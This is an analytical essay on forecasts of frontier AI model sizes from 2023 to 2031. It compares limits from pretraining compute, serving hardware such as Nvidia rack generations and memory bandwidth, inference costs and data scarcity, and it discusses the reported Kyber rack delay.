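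The GB200's ceiling of 27 trillion is the better one for 2026, although the same rules give only 20 trillion for the newer GB300, which has 50% more memory and the same bandwidth. The rules assume that the operator fills all of the memory. Reading the GB300's full memory takes 36 milliseconds, which allows only a single rack. But an operator could leave a third of that memory empty and use two racks, as with the GB200, which would raise the ceiling to 27 trillion.

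Because P has to be a whole number, small changes in read time can also change the ceiling. Nesov puts Rubin Ultra's bandwidth at 3.6 to 4 terabytes per second per stack. At the upper end of that range, the read time would be 12 milliseconds, a fifth rack would fit, and the ceiling would rise to 553 trillion.

All of these ceilings are somewhat high because they include only the time spent reading HBM. Nesov expects about 60 tokens per second in practice, once network delays and arithmetic are included.

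A ceiling also applies only once companies have installed enough of the hardware, which *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates happens one year after release. Nesov attributes the delay to limited factory capacity and the labour needed for assembly and construction. Suppliers cannot make every component at once, so the first systems of a new generation usually go into service several months to a year before most of the others.

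Companies may need more than one year after a rack is released to deploy it at scale. In the same thread, written in late 2025, Nesov pointed out that GB200 racks came out in 2024 but gigawatt-scale sites would follow only in 2026. He expected companies to have enough Rubin Ultra racks in late 2028 at the earliest, and plausibly in 2029. The 2026 post uses 2028, the early end of that range.

### From electrical power to pretraining compute

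To estimate pretraining compute, Nesov starts from the electrical power available for one run:

C = G × n × F × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds

G is the power in gigawatts, n is the number of compute dies that a gigawatt can run, and F is the peak speed of one die in FLOP per second. A compute die is a single processor chip, and each Blackwell or Rubin package has two. The last two factors come from Nesov's assumptions that the dies run at 40% of peak speed and that training lasts three months.

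A GB200 rack has 144 dies and draws 140 to 180 kilowatts, plus perhaps 10% for networking equipment, so one gigawatt can run 730,000 to 930,000 dies. Nesov's example is OpenAI's Abilene site, which has 800,000 dies. Each die can do 2.5 × 10^15 FP8 operations per second, so a gigawatt of these racks provides about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months.

The same calculation gives about 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP per gigawatt for the older H100 and 1.6 × 10^28 for Rubin. Feynman would provide about 2 × 10^28, but its power draw and speed are guesses.

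Nesov supposes that a leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of its own compute at the end of 2025 and will have 3 to 4 at the end of 2026 and 10 at the end of 2027. For later years, he derives 17 gigawatts per company in 2028, 28 in 2029 and 40 in 2030 from an estimate of worldwide AI compute by the research firm SemiAnalysis. From 2027 on, he assigns a quarter to a third of the previous year-end total to a single pretraining run, which gives 1 gigawatt for the models of 2027, 3 for 2028, 5 for 2029, 7 for 2030 and 11 for 2031.

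Nesov forecasts that companies will pretrain on older hardware than they use for serving, because the newest racks have the largest scale-up systems, which help most with decode, while a pretraining run can use the previous generation. In this forecast, companies pretrain the models of 2027 and 2028 on Blackwell, those of 2029 and 2030 on Rubin, and those of 2031 on Feynman. This lowers pretraining compute relative to the serving ceiling of the same year.

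The compute estimates also assume that companies pretrain even their largest models in FP8. Nesov infers this from the design of Rubin, which is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, while earlier generations were twice as fast. If a company had to use BF16 in 2029, the same 5 gigawatts would provide about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^28.

### From pretraining compute to model size

Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a fixed number of training tokens per active parameter determines the size. If r is that ratio, then

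N_active = √( C / (6 × r) )

Nesov uses 120 tokens per active parameter at a sparsity of 8 and 240 at a sparsity of 30. He starts from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which gives 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens as the best split for a dense model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 41 tokens per parameter. He multiplies that ratio by three or six, factors that come from his own reading of a chart, because sparser models do best with fewer active parameters and more text. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found this effect, and the newer experiments in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) confirm it.

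For 2026, Nesov assumes 200,000 H100s, which draw about 300 megawatts and provide 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The calculation is then:

- 6 × 120 is 720, and 1.3 × 10^27 divided by 720 is 1.8 × 10^24.
- The square root is 1.3 × 10^12, so the model has 1.3 trillion active parameters.
- At 120 tokens per active parameter, it trains on about 160 trillion tokens.
- At a sparsity of 8, it has about 10 trillion total parameters.

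Nesov assumes that companies have up to 200 trillion unique tokens to train on, perhaps half of them text. That is just enough for the 2026 model, but developers of later models have to repeat the data. Each full pass through the data is called an epoch.

To correct for the shortage, Nesov divides the number of tokens a compute-optimal model would need by the number available, then takes the square root. He multiplies the number of active parameters by this factor and assumes the developer trains for that many epochs. Compute stays the same because the number of tokens processed falls by the same factor.

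He cites a paper of May 2026 for this rule and says it supports the rule only vaguely. The paper is probably *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026), which found that beyond some amount of repetition, a developer does better with a larger model and fewer epochs. Its tests used around 10^19 FLOP, about two billion times less than the run Nesov expects for 2028.

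For that run, 3 gigawatts of Blackwell racks provide 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and Nesov raises the sparsity to 30:

- 6 × 240 is 1,440, and 2 × 10^28 divided by 1,440 is 1.4 × 10^25.
- The square root gives 3.7 trillion active parameters, which would need about 900 trillion tokens.
- Only 200 trillion are available, a shortfall of 4.5, and the square root of 4.5 is about 2.1.
- The corrected model has 3.7 × 2.1, or about 7.9 trillion active parameters, and trains for 2.1 epochs.
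- At a sparsity of 30, it has about 240 trillion total parameters.

As a check, 2.1 epochs of 200 trillion tokens is 420 trillion tokens, and 6 × 7.9 trillion × 420 trillion is again about 2 × 10^28.

Combining the two steps gives a single formula for any year in which data is short, with U as the number of unique tokens:

N_active = (C / 6)^(3/4) / ( r^(1/4) × U^(1/2) )

A tenfold increase in compute supports 3.2 times as many active parameters when there is enough data, and 5.6 times as many once data is short. The shortage therefore makes models larger, though they perform worse than models trained with the same compute on enough fresh text.

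In the formula, model size depends most on sparsity, because total parameters are nearly proportional to it. Halving the amount of unique data raises the size by 41%, while doubling the token ratio lowers it by only 16%. A commenter under the post objected that the best ratio rises with compute, but even a ratio of 480 would leave the 2028 model with 200 trillion parameters.

### The estimates for 2023 to 2031

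The figures below are Nesov's estimates or follow directly from them, and parameter counts are in trillions. The compute figure for 2023 comes from rumours about GPT-4, and those for later years combine Nvidia's announcements with Nesov's guesses.

| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Sparsity | Active parameters | Compute-optimal total parameters | Serving ceiling in FP4 | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
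| 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 1.3 | About equal |
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 | 0.53 | 4.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 | Serving hardware |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 27 | Pretraining compute |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8 | 1.3 | 10 | 20 to 27 | Pretraining compute |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 8 | 3.8 | 30 | 83 | Pretraining compute (serving hardware at sparsity 30) |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 30 | 7.9 | 240 | 442 | Pretraining compute |
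| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 30 | 22 | 650 | 1,700 | Pretraining compute |
| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 30 | 26 | 790 | 2,900 | Pretraining compute |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 30 | 48 | 1,400 | At least 2,900 | Pretraining compute |

Repeating the calculation gives about 670 trillion for 2029 rather than 650 trillion, a difference that does not affect the comparison. Nesov puts the data shortfall for that year at a factor of 8.5, but 1,800 trillion tokens are nine times the available 200 trillion.

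The ceiling for 2030 is based on a second version of Feynman, with an estimated read time of 14 milliseconds and 740 terabytes per system, so four systems fit in the pipeline. Nesov did not estimate what Nvidia will sell after that, and did not need to for 2031, because three systems of the first Feynman version could serve that year's model.

By 2031 the developer would repeat the data 3.9 times. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), small dense models with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter reached their lowest loss at about four epochs on web text and about three on code. Nesov's 2031 model would have about four unique tokens per active parameter, so repeating the data 3.9 times is plausible for text but may be too much for code. The comparison is rough because the experiments stopped at 1.2 billion parameters.

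### Why serving hardware was tightest in 2024

By 2024, hardware for training had improved much more than hardware for serving. An H100 can do 2 × 10^15 FP8 operations per second. That is nearly seven times as many as an A100, which does not support FP8, can do in BF16. Nesov supposes that companies trained the largest models of 2024 on about 32,000 H100s, compared with the 20,000 to 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Pretraining compute therefore rose about tenfold in a year, and the compute-optimal size tripled to 4.2 trillion parameters.

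But companies still served their models on eight-GPU servers. The H200 had more memory than the H100, but its memory stacks took at least as long to read. At 30 milliseconds per read, only one server fits in the pipeline, so the H200 did not raise the limit on model size.

The gap between the compute-optimal size and the ceiling closed when 72-GPU racks arrived. The racks raised the ceiling about twentyfold, while the threefold increase in pretraining compute for 2025 raised the compute-optimal size only 1.7-fold. The table's figures for 2025 are too optimistic, though, because most of the new racks were due in 2026.

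### Why the answer changes in 2028

The table shows pretraining compute as the lower limit from 2025 on, but Nesov dates the change to 2028 because the earlier rows assume a sparsity of 8 to accommodate the hardware. Abnar and colleagues found that greater sparsity lowered the loss at every compute budget they tried, as long as nothing restricted total parameters. Nesov reads their results as showing that a model with a sparsity of 8 matches a dense model trained with three times as much compute, and a model with a sparsity of 30 matches one trained with six times as much. A company that could serve the larger model would therefore prefer a sparsity of 30.

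Repeating the calculation at a sparsity of 30 gives about 30 trillion total parameters for 2026, above the ceiling of 20 to 27 trillion, and 96 trillion for 2027, above the ceiling of 83 trillion. The sparser model first fits in 2028, when it has 240 trillion parameters and the ceiling is 442 trillion. Between 2027 and 2028 the model grows by a factor of 2.5, while the ceiling rises more than fivefold because Kyber racks have more than five times as much memory and reading all of it takes no longer.

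Serving hardware thus limits sparsity until 2027, but companies can still use all their pretraining compute. Whether this counts as a hardware limit depends on which model a company would otherwise have built. The company loses about half the benefit of sparsity, by Nesov's estimate, but can still train and serve a model of compute-optimal size at the lower sparsity.

The same fallback would be available in 2028. At a sparsity of 8, that year's compute supports a model with 9.4 trillion active and 75 trillion total parameters, which four ordinary Rubin racks could only just serve. A company without Kyber racks could therefore still use its 2 × 10^28 FLOP, but its model would be weaker and would cost more to run because each token would use 19% more active parameters.

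After 2028, pretraining compute and the serving ceiling both grow more slowly. In Nesov's estimates, pretraining compute grows elevenfold from 2028 to 2031, and the compute-optimal model size grows sixfold. Much of the growth in size comes from the data shortage. With unlimited text, the compute-optimal model in 2031 would have about 370 trillion total parameters, roughly a quarter of Nesov's figure. The serving ceiling is more than high enough even for his larger model, so his conclusion for 2031 does not depend on companies finding more data.

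The conclusion has the least room for error in 2028, when the ceiling is 1.8 times the compute-optimal size, compared with 2.6 times in 2029 and 3.7 times in 2030. Nesov notes that two eight-rack Feynman systems could serve the 2029 model in FP8, although the weights would fill slightly more than half of their memory. But later hardware is more speculative, so the wider margins do not make the later forecasts more reliable overall.

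If Nesov is right about 2028, companies will have some spare serving capacity, and he expects them to use it for speed. Under his rules, three Kyber racks can serve a model with up to 332 trillion parameters, which is enough for one with 240 trillion. A pass takes 26 milliseconds through three racks, instead of 33 through four. At three tokens per pass, each user would receive about 115 tokens per second.

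### The assumptions behind the estimate

The 2028 result depends on the following assumptions, and for most of them one can calculate how large an error would reverse the result.

1. Enough customers will pay for the largest model that a company can train. The 2028 model has six times as many active parameters as the 2026 model, so each token needs six times as much arithmetic. Nesov's argument that companies have little reason to stay far below the serving ceiling applies to total parameters. It does not cover active parameters, which account for much of the cost of use.

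2. Nvidia delivers its larger racks on schedule, with memory as fast as Nesov expects, and companies install them in large numbers within a year. The post predates the reported delay of the Kyber rack. Without Kyber, the 2028 ceiling would stay at 83 trillion, and serving hardware would again limit sparsity. The ceilings also leave out other suppliers. Google's Ironwood chips have at least 50 terabytes in one scale-up system, according to Nesov, which is more than twice as much as a Rubin rack, so companies with access to them may be able to use greater sparsity sooner.

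3. Developers choose a sparsity of 30 from 2028, have 200 trillion unique tokens, and divide any shortfall equally between repetition and a larger model. At 7.9 trillion active parameters, the ceiling of 442 trillion allows a sparsity of up to 56. Serving hardware would therefore set the limit again if developers preferred much sparser models. It would also do so if they had fewer than about 57 trillion unique tokens, because the correction would then make the model too large for the racks.

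4. Each leading company has 10 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2027 and uses 3 of them for one three-month pretraining run in FP8. Slower growth would strengthen Nesov's conclusion, since it would leave the racks with more room. Faster growth would weaken it. A run of more than about 4.6 × 10^28 FLOP, 2.3 times his figure, would produce a model above the 2028 ceiling.

5. Users want 80 tokens per second, speculative decoding triples the speed, and FP4 weights are accurate enough for the largest models. A target above 115 tokens per second would shorten the pipeline to two Kyber racks and lower the 2028 ceiling to 221 trillion parameters, slightly below the 240 trillion that pretraining compute supports. The ceiling would be the same if speculative decoding only doubled the speed, or if the company had to serve the weights in FP8.

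## The view that the cost of use decides model size

Nesov's forecast assumes that enough customers will pay for the largest model a company can train. If they won't, the company may do better with a model smaller than either limit allows. A small model trained on more text can match a larger one. It takes more compute to train, but each token costs less to generate. On this view, a company that expects heavy use picks the size with the lowest combined cost of pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving, even if its chips could train and run a larger model.

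### Adding future use to the training budget

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this argument into a calculation. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the amount of compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana's group fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its whole life:

minimise 6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_use, with L(N, D) held fixed

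D_use is the number of tokens that users will send to and receive from the model. Each token takes only two operations per parameter because serving has no backward pass. The models in the paper are dense, but in a sparse model N would be the number of active parameters.

Sardana and colleagues solve the problem numerically, but the condition for the best split follows from the same equations:

αA/N^α = (1 + S) × βB/D^β

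S is the compute spent on use divided by the compute spent on pretraining. If nobody uses the model, S is zero and the condition is the one Hoffmann and colleagues found. As S rises, the best model has fewer parameters and more training tokens. With the illustrative values given earlier (α and β both about 0.35, and 20 tokens per parameter without use), the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is 20 × (1 + S)^2.9. That is about 26 tokens per parameter if use takes a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and about 145 if the two take the same amount.

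The paper's examples use the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 7 billion parameters and expects 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is a slightly smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, trained on 18% more text. For the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training text. Training that model takes 29% more compute, but serving each token takes 55% less, so total compute falls by 28%.

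These recommendations go far beyond the ratios that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. To check them, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The smallest model was still improving at 10,000, and the larger ones, which stopped at 1,000 or earlier, showed no sign of levelling off. But the formula, when fitted only to runs of ordinary length, overestimated how much the extra text would help. The best model for heavy use is therefore probably somewhat larger than the formula suggests.

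The number of operations is also only a rough guide to cost, because chips do much less useful arithmetic per second during decode than during training. The paper assumes that chips run at 50% of peak speed for training and prefill but 1% for decode. Under these assumptions, for 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality, although it needs only 1.3% more operations than the equal-quality model that needs the fewest. A company that runs thousands of requests per batch should do far better than 1%, so choosing a large model adds less to its costs.

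The calculation takes quality as given, so a company can use it to work out how to build a model of a certain quality cheaply, but not how good a model to build. It also assumes that the company can predict demand before training and has as much fresh text as it wants.

### Equal costs for pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving

Pope, in his lecture for Patel, adds reinforcement learning to the sum and replaces the scaling law with a rule of thumb. When one cost falls as another rises, their total is often lowest near the point where they are equal. He therefore guesses that companies spend about the same amount on each of three things:

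- Pretraining costs 6 × N × D_pre.
- Reinforcement learning costs between 2 and 6 × N × D_RL, divided by e.
- Serving costs 2 × N × D_use, divided by e.

N is again the number of active parameters, and each D is the number of tokens in its stage. The efficiency e is how fast the chips run decode-heavy work relative to pretraining. Pope estimates it at about 30%.

N appears in all three costs, so it cancels when they are set equal. Setting pretraining equal to serving gives D_pre = (2/6)/0.3 × D_use, or about 1.1 × D_use. For reinforcement learning, the factor is between 1.1 and 3.3, and Pope settled on 1.5. A company should therefore pretrain a model on about as many tokens as it will process for users, and use somewhat fewer in reinforcement learning. Patel suggested giving half the budget to serving and half to all training, and Pope agreed this was equally defensible.

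To estimate the number of tokens served, Pope guesses that a large company processes 500 million tokens per second and replaces its model after two months, which comes to 2.6 × 10^15 tokens. Since the company has several models, he assigns a tenth of this to one model and rounds down to 200 trillion. Patel had heard a similar figure for pretraining, 150 trillion, but did not say where it came from. Pope then guesses that the model has 100 billion active parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal model of that size would train on 2 trillion tokens. The claim that frontier models are "100x over-trained" is based on 200 trillion being a hundred times that number.

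The factor of a hundred overstates how much the cost of use has reduced model size, because the ratio of 20 comes from dense models and Pope is describing sparse ones. With Nesov's ratio of 120 for a sparsity of 8, the same guesses give 12 to 17 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. A compute-optimal model trained with the same compute would have about 350 to 400 billion active parameters, so on these numbers the cost of use has made the model about four times smaller.

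That roughly matches the scaling law. If the three costs are equal, reinforcement learning and serving together cost twice as much as pretraining, so S is 2 and the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises 23-fold. A hundredfold rise would require S to be 4. But the match only weakly supports the view, because every input is a guess or hearsay, and the exponents come from small dense models.

The scaling law also shows why Pope's rule can be roughly right without being exact. When demand for a model of a given quality rises, the company trains a smaller model for longer, which raises the cost of pretraining and holds down the cost of use. With the same exponents, demand has to grow about 500-fold before the best S goes from 1 to 10. The two costs therefore stay within a factor of ten of each other over a wide range of demand, but they need not be equal.

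Pope notes that a new model may turn out worse than its competitors and go unused, so a company should discount the tokens it expects to serve and spend less on pretraining than the rule suggests. The rule also leaves out research experiments, which take a large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five leading developers divide their chips between research, training and inference. These estimates test the split better than Pope's guesses do.

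### Reinforcement learning as a serving load

During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts called rollouts. Pope's figure ranges from 2 to 6 operations per parameter, depending on the share of rollouts the company trains on, because only those need a backward pass. A company that trains on a quarter of its rollouts performs an average of three operations per parameter for each token.

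Rollouts are generated by decoding, so limits on serving speed also apply during training. At 80 tokens per second, a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes 21 minutes. It takes 50 minutes at 33 tokens per second, the speed calculated earlier for a model with 4.2 trillion parameters on 2024 servers. If each weight update has to wait for fresh rollouts, a thousand updates take about two weeks at the higher speed and five weeks at the lower one. Buying more chips lets the company run more rollouts at once, but it doesn't shorten each one.

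A company can't avoid this load by selling a large model to only a few customers. Even if nobody used the model, reinforcement learning that cost as much as pretraining would make S equal to 1, and the best model would still be smaller than the compute-optimal one.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The best-known case of a company cutting back is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. The comparison covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

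Epoch AI attributes the smaller run mainly to better returns from post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. As a rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now match one that had needed $200 million of pretraining.

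OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself. But post-training a larger model takes more time and compute, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors to release something soon. The cost of serving appears only in a footnote, as another possible motive of unclear importance. The footnote also notes that OpenAI could have distilled a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it.

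GPT-4.5 may also have been a disappointment. Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is an informal name for an update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to make a low-precision estimate that 3.5 Sonnet was trained with about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

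Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, that is between 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16 and 1.1 × 10^27 in FP8, or roughly 3 to 30 times the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so much less compute could produce a better coding model, OpenAI had good reason to change its approach even if serving had cost nothing. GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that the cost of use decides model size.

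OpenAI has since returned to larger pretraining runs. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, a SemiAnalysis report by Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), describes GPT-5.5 as the company's first pretraining scale-up since GPT-4.5. It adds that the model's widely advertised training on 100,000 GB200 chips consisted only of reinforcement learning. The title of The Next Web's article, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, makes a stronger claim, which is hard to reconcile with Li's evidence that OpenAI trained several new models in between. Li's evidence is consistent with the SemiAnalysis claim if those models were no larger.

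Epoch AI had predicted this return. It reasoned that developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up much of the total, after which further growth would require larger budgets. It forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 is now out, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used, so nobody outside the company can confirm the forecast. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

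GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4. Kan and colleagues argue that customers should care about the cost per task, because a stronger model often needs fewer tokens for the same work. GPT-5.5 costs the same per task as GPT-5.4 if it uses half as many tokens. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus, but Kan and colleagues thought that shorter answers offset much of the difference. Sardana's calculation assumes that models of equal quality process the same number of tokens whatever their size. If larger models use fewer reasoning tokens, the cheapest model for a task may be larger than the calculation suggests.

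### Nesov's reply

Nesov responds that companies have little reason to limit total parameters, because the cost of use depends on active parameters and the KV cache. The cost of an input token rises in proportion to active parameters. With long contexts, the cost of an output token depends mostly on reading the cache, and he expects the cache to grow no faster than the square root of active parameters. As models grow, the cost of output tokens should therefore rise more slowly than the cost of input tokens.

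On this basis, he estimates what a company might charge for the 2028 model in his forecast, which has 240 trillion total parameters and 7.9 trillion active ones. He starts from Claude Mythos 5, which sells for $10 per million input tokens, and assumes it has 1.3 trillion active parameters.

- The 2028 model has 6 times as many active parameters, so each input token needs 6 times as much arithmetic.
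- A Rubin die does 3.5 times as many four-bit operations per second as a GB200 die.
- A Rubin rack draws 225 kilowatts instead of 140, and a gigawatt site may cost 20% more per year, so an hour on a Rubin die costs about 1.9 times as much.
- Each operation is therefore about 1.8 times cheaper, and 6 divided by 1.8 is 3.3.

The price would be $33 per million input tokens and five times that, $165, per million output tokens. The result depends moderately on the power figures. Nesov elsewhere gives 140 to 180 kilowatts for a GB200 rack, and at 180 kilowatts the input price would be about $26. He also thinks Mythos 5 may sell at a gross margin above 70%, in which case serving the 2028 model would cost less than $10 per million input tokens.

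The arithmetic may cost even less. A two-die GB200 chip can do 10^16 four-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it would take 11 minutes to pass a million input tokens through 1.3 trillion active parameters. At Pope's casual figure of $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about 36 cents. The estimate leaves out attention, idle hardware and the research that prices have to cover, and a GB200 may well cost more than $2 an hour. But if it is even roughly right, the $10 price depends more on what customers will pay than on what the arithmetic costs, and Anthropic has a lot of room to lower it.

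The estimate depends heavily on Mythos 5's active parameter count. If that count were far below 1.3 trillion, the increase to 7.9 trillion would be much more than sixfold, and the price would rise in proportion.

Adding total parameters also raises the cost of use somewhat near the serving ceiling, because weights take memory away from the KV cache. Suppose a model's weights fill a quarter of a rack, and doubling the number of experts makes them fill half. The space for the cache shrinks from three quarters of the rack to one half, so the rack can serve a third fewer requests at once, while reading all of its memory takes as long as before. If memory bandwidth is the limit, each output token then costs 50% more. A second rack would reduce the increase to about 25%, but each request would run more slowly. When the weights fill only a tenth of the rack, doubling them adds 12.5% to the cost,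 so Nesov's claim holds best for models well below the ceiling.

### The limit on active parameters

Cost can still limit total size indirectly, because total parameters are active parameters multiplied by sparsity. Suppose that in 2028 a company decides that customers will not pay for more than 2 trillion active parameters, about a quarter of Nesov's figure. At a sparsity of 30, its model would have 60 trillion total parameters, far below both the compute-optimal size of 240 trillion and the serving ceiling of 442 trillion. The company could reach 240 trillion only by raising the sparsity to 120. Nesov's reply gives it a reason to add experts but not active parameters.

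The company would struggle to use all its pretraining compute on such a model. Training 2 trillion active parameters with 2 × 10^28 FLOP takes about 1,700 trillion tokens, so the company would have to repeat Nesov's 200 trillion unique tokens more than eight times. Sardana's group assumed plentiful text, so longer training could easily substitute for size. Without plentiful text, a company that wants a cheap model has to make the pretraining run smaller and use the remaining compute for reinforcement learning or serving. Pretraining compute would then not be the limit in 2028, even though Nesov calculated the two ceilings correctly.

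The case for small models is weakest for a company's most expensive model. Sardana and colleagues calculate that the compute-optimal size is nearly the cheapest when a model processes far fewer tokens in use than in training. A high price keeps demand low, so a company can sell a very large model to the customers who need it most and a smaller one to everyone else. The large model can also earn back its cost through distillation, which uses it to improve the smaller one. OpenAI already sells a distilled version of GPT-5.3. Kan and colleagues distinguish this version from the faster service tiers because it is a smaller and weaker model.

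Reinforcement learning is a large cost even for a model with few customers, and like the cost of serving, it rises with active parameters. The company also needs enough buyers at the higher price. For work that both models can do, Nesov's 2028 model would be cheaper than Mythos 5 only if it used less than a third as many tokens. Most of its sales at $33 and $165 would therefore have to come from work that cheaper models cannot do reliably.

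## Whether larger connected systems and faster memory arrive on time

Nesov forecasts that pretraining compute will become the tighter limit on model size in 2028, because by then companies will have installed Nvidia's 144-package Kyber racks alongside the current 72-package Oberon racks. Soon after Nesov published the forecast, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would not ship until 2028, more than a year late. If companies then need another year to install Kyber in large numbers, as Nesov assumes, most will have to serve their 2028 models on other hardware.

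### The reported Kyber delay

SemiAnalysis attributes the delay to Kyber's midplane, a circuit board that it says manufacturers have great difficulty making without defects. Every link between GPUs runs through this one rigid board, which replaces the cables that connect GPUs to switch chips in an Oberon rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) cites trade analyses that describe a board of 78 layers, close to a square metre, with copper traces no more than 25 micrometres apart. A cabled version of the rack would need more than 20,000 cables.

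Nvidia had two other ways to connect more than 72 packages. NVL72x2 would have joined two Oberon racks back to back, but SemiAnalysis says Nvidia cancelled it after its largest customers objected to running two cabinets as one machine. NVL576 would join eight racks with optical links. SemiAnalysis expects NVL576 to be late or scarce because it thinks no optical switch will be ready for production before Feynman, the generation after Rubin. If so, the largest Rubin Ultra system of 2027 would have 72 packages, the same as today.

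Nvidia replied that "our roadmap is intact" but did not say whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that Nvidia denied the rumour and that Taiwanese suppliers did not expect it to change the chip roadmap. A week later, chief executive Jensen Huang promised large volumes of the current Rubin machines but did not address Kyber, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

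The newest statements come from November 2026, after Huang had resigned. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the roadmap still has Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. These dates are for chips, so Nvidia could meet both even if Rubin Ultra shipped in Oberon racks in 2027 and the Kyber rack didn't ship until 2028.

A product Nvidia announced the same month is consistent with larger systems arriving in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) describes a scientific computing chip, due in 2028, that uses the seventh generation of Nvidia's GPU links. Earlier disclosures indicated that this generation would allow larger scale-up systems. This is weak support, and the only direct evidence for the delay is still one firm's reporting, but Nvidia has not given a date for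 Kyber that contradicts it.

### A smaller Rubin Ultra

Nvidia also appears to have reduced the Rubin Ultra package from four compute dies to two. *Probleme beim Packaging* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Nvidia dropped the original four-die design in June 2026 because of problems with packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into one unit.

This affects Nesov's ceiling of 442 trillion parameters, which assumes 16 memory stacks of 48 gigabytes in each package. If each die keeps its four stacks, a two-die package has eight, or 384 gigabytes. A Kyber rack would then have 55 terabytes instead of 111, and half the bandwidth. Reading the memory would take as long as before, so the pipeline could still have four racks, and the ceiling would fall to 221 trillion.

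That is slightly less than the 240 trillion parameters of Nesov's 2028 model, but the shortfall hardly matters. That model's weights would fill 54% of the memory in four racks, slightly above the 50% in Nesov's rule of thumb. At 3.6 terabytes per second per stack, a step would take about 35 milliseconds, still within the limit for 80 tokens per second. The operator would have somewhat less room for the KV cache and pay a little more per token. The smaller package therefore removes most of the spare capacity Nesov expected in 2028, but it would not by itself make serving hardware the limit.

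### The 2028 comparison without Kyber

Without Kyber, the gap is much larger. The following figures come from applying Nesov's rules to ordinary Rubin racks; neither Nesov nor Nvidia has published them for 2028.

Rubin's memory has turned out slower than Nesov assumed. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that in early September Nvidia lowered the listed bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second per GPU, without an announcement. At that speed, reading all 288 gigabytes takes 15 milliseconds. The rules still allow four racks, but with nothing to spare, since 75 divided by 15 is exactly 5. The ceiling therefore stays at 83 trillion parameters. If the memory were any slower, only three racks would fit and the ceiling would fall to 62 trillion.

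The 240-trillion-parameter model is nearly three times too large for these racks. The 75-trillion-parameter fallback, which has a sparsity of 8, still fits, and the racks would allow a sparsity of up to about 9.

A company could also serve the 240-trillion-parameter model and accept a lower speed. In FP4 the weights take 120 terabytes, or half the memory of 12 racks. At the original memory speed, each request would get about 36 tokens per second. At the revised speed, reading the weights takes 86 milliseconds and reading the cache takes another 8, so the rate falls to about 32. Moving data between racks would slow it further, to about 26 tokens per second if each of the 11 moves took 2 milliseconds, which is within the range Pope guesses.

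Rubin Ultra would help somewhat even in the old Oberon rack. With 72 two-die packages, each rack would have 27.6 terabytes of memory, and four racks could hold a model of up to 111 trillion parameters, which would allow a sparsity of about 12. The 240-trillion-parameter model would need nine racks and run at about 46 tokens per second.

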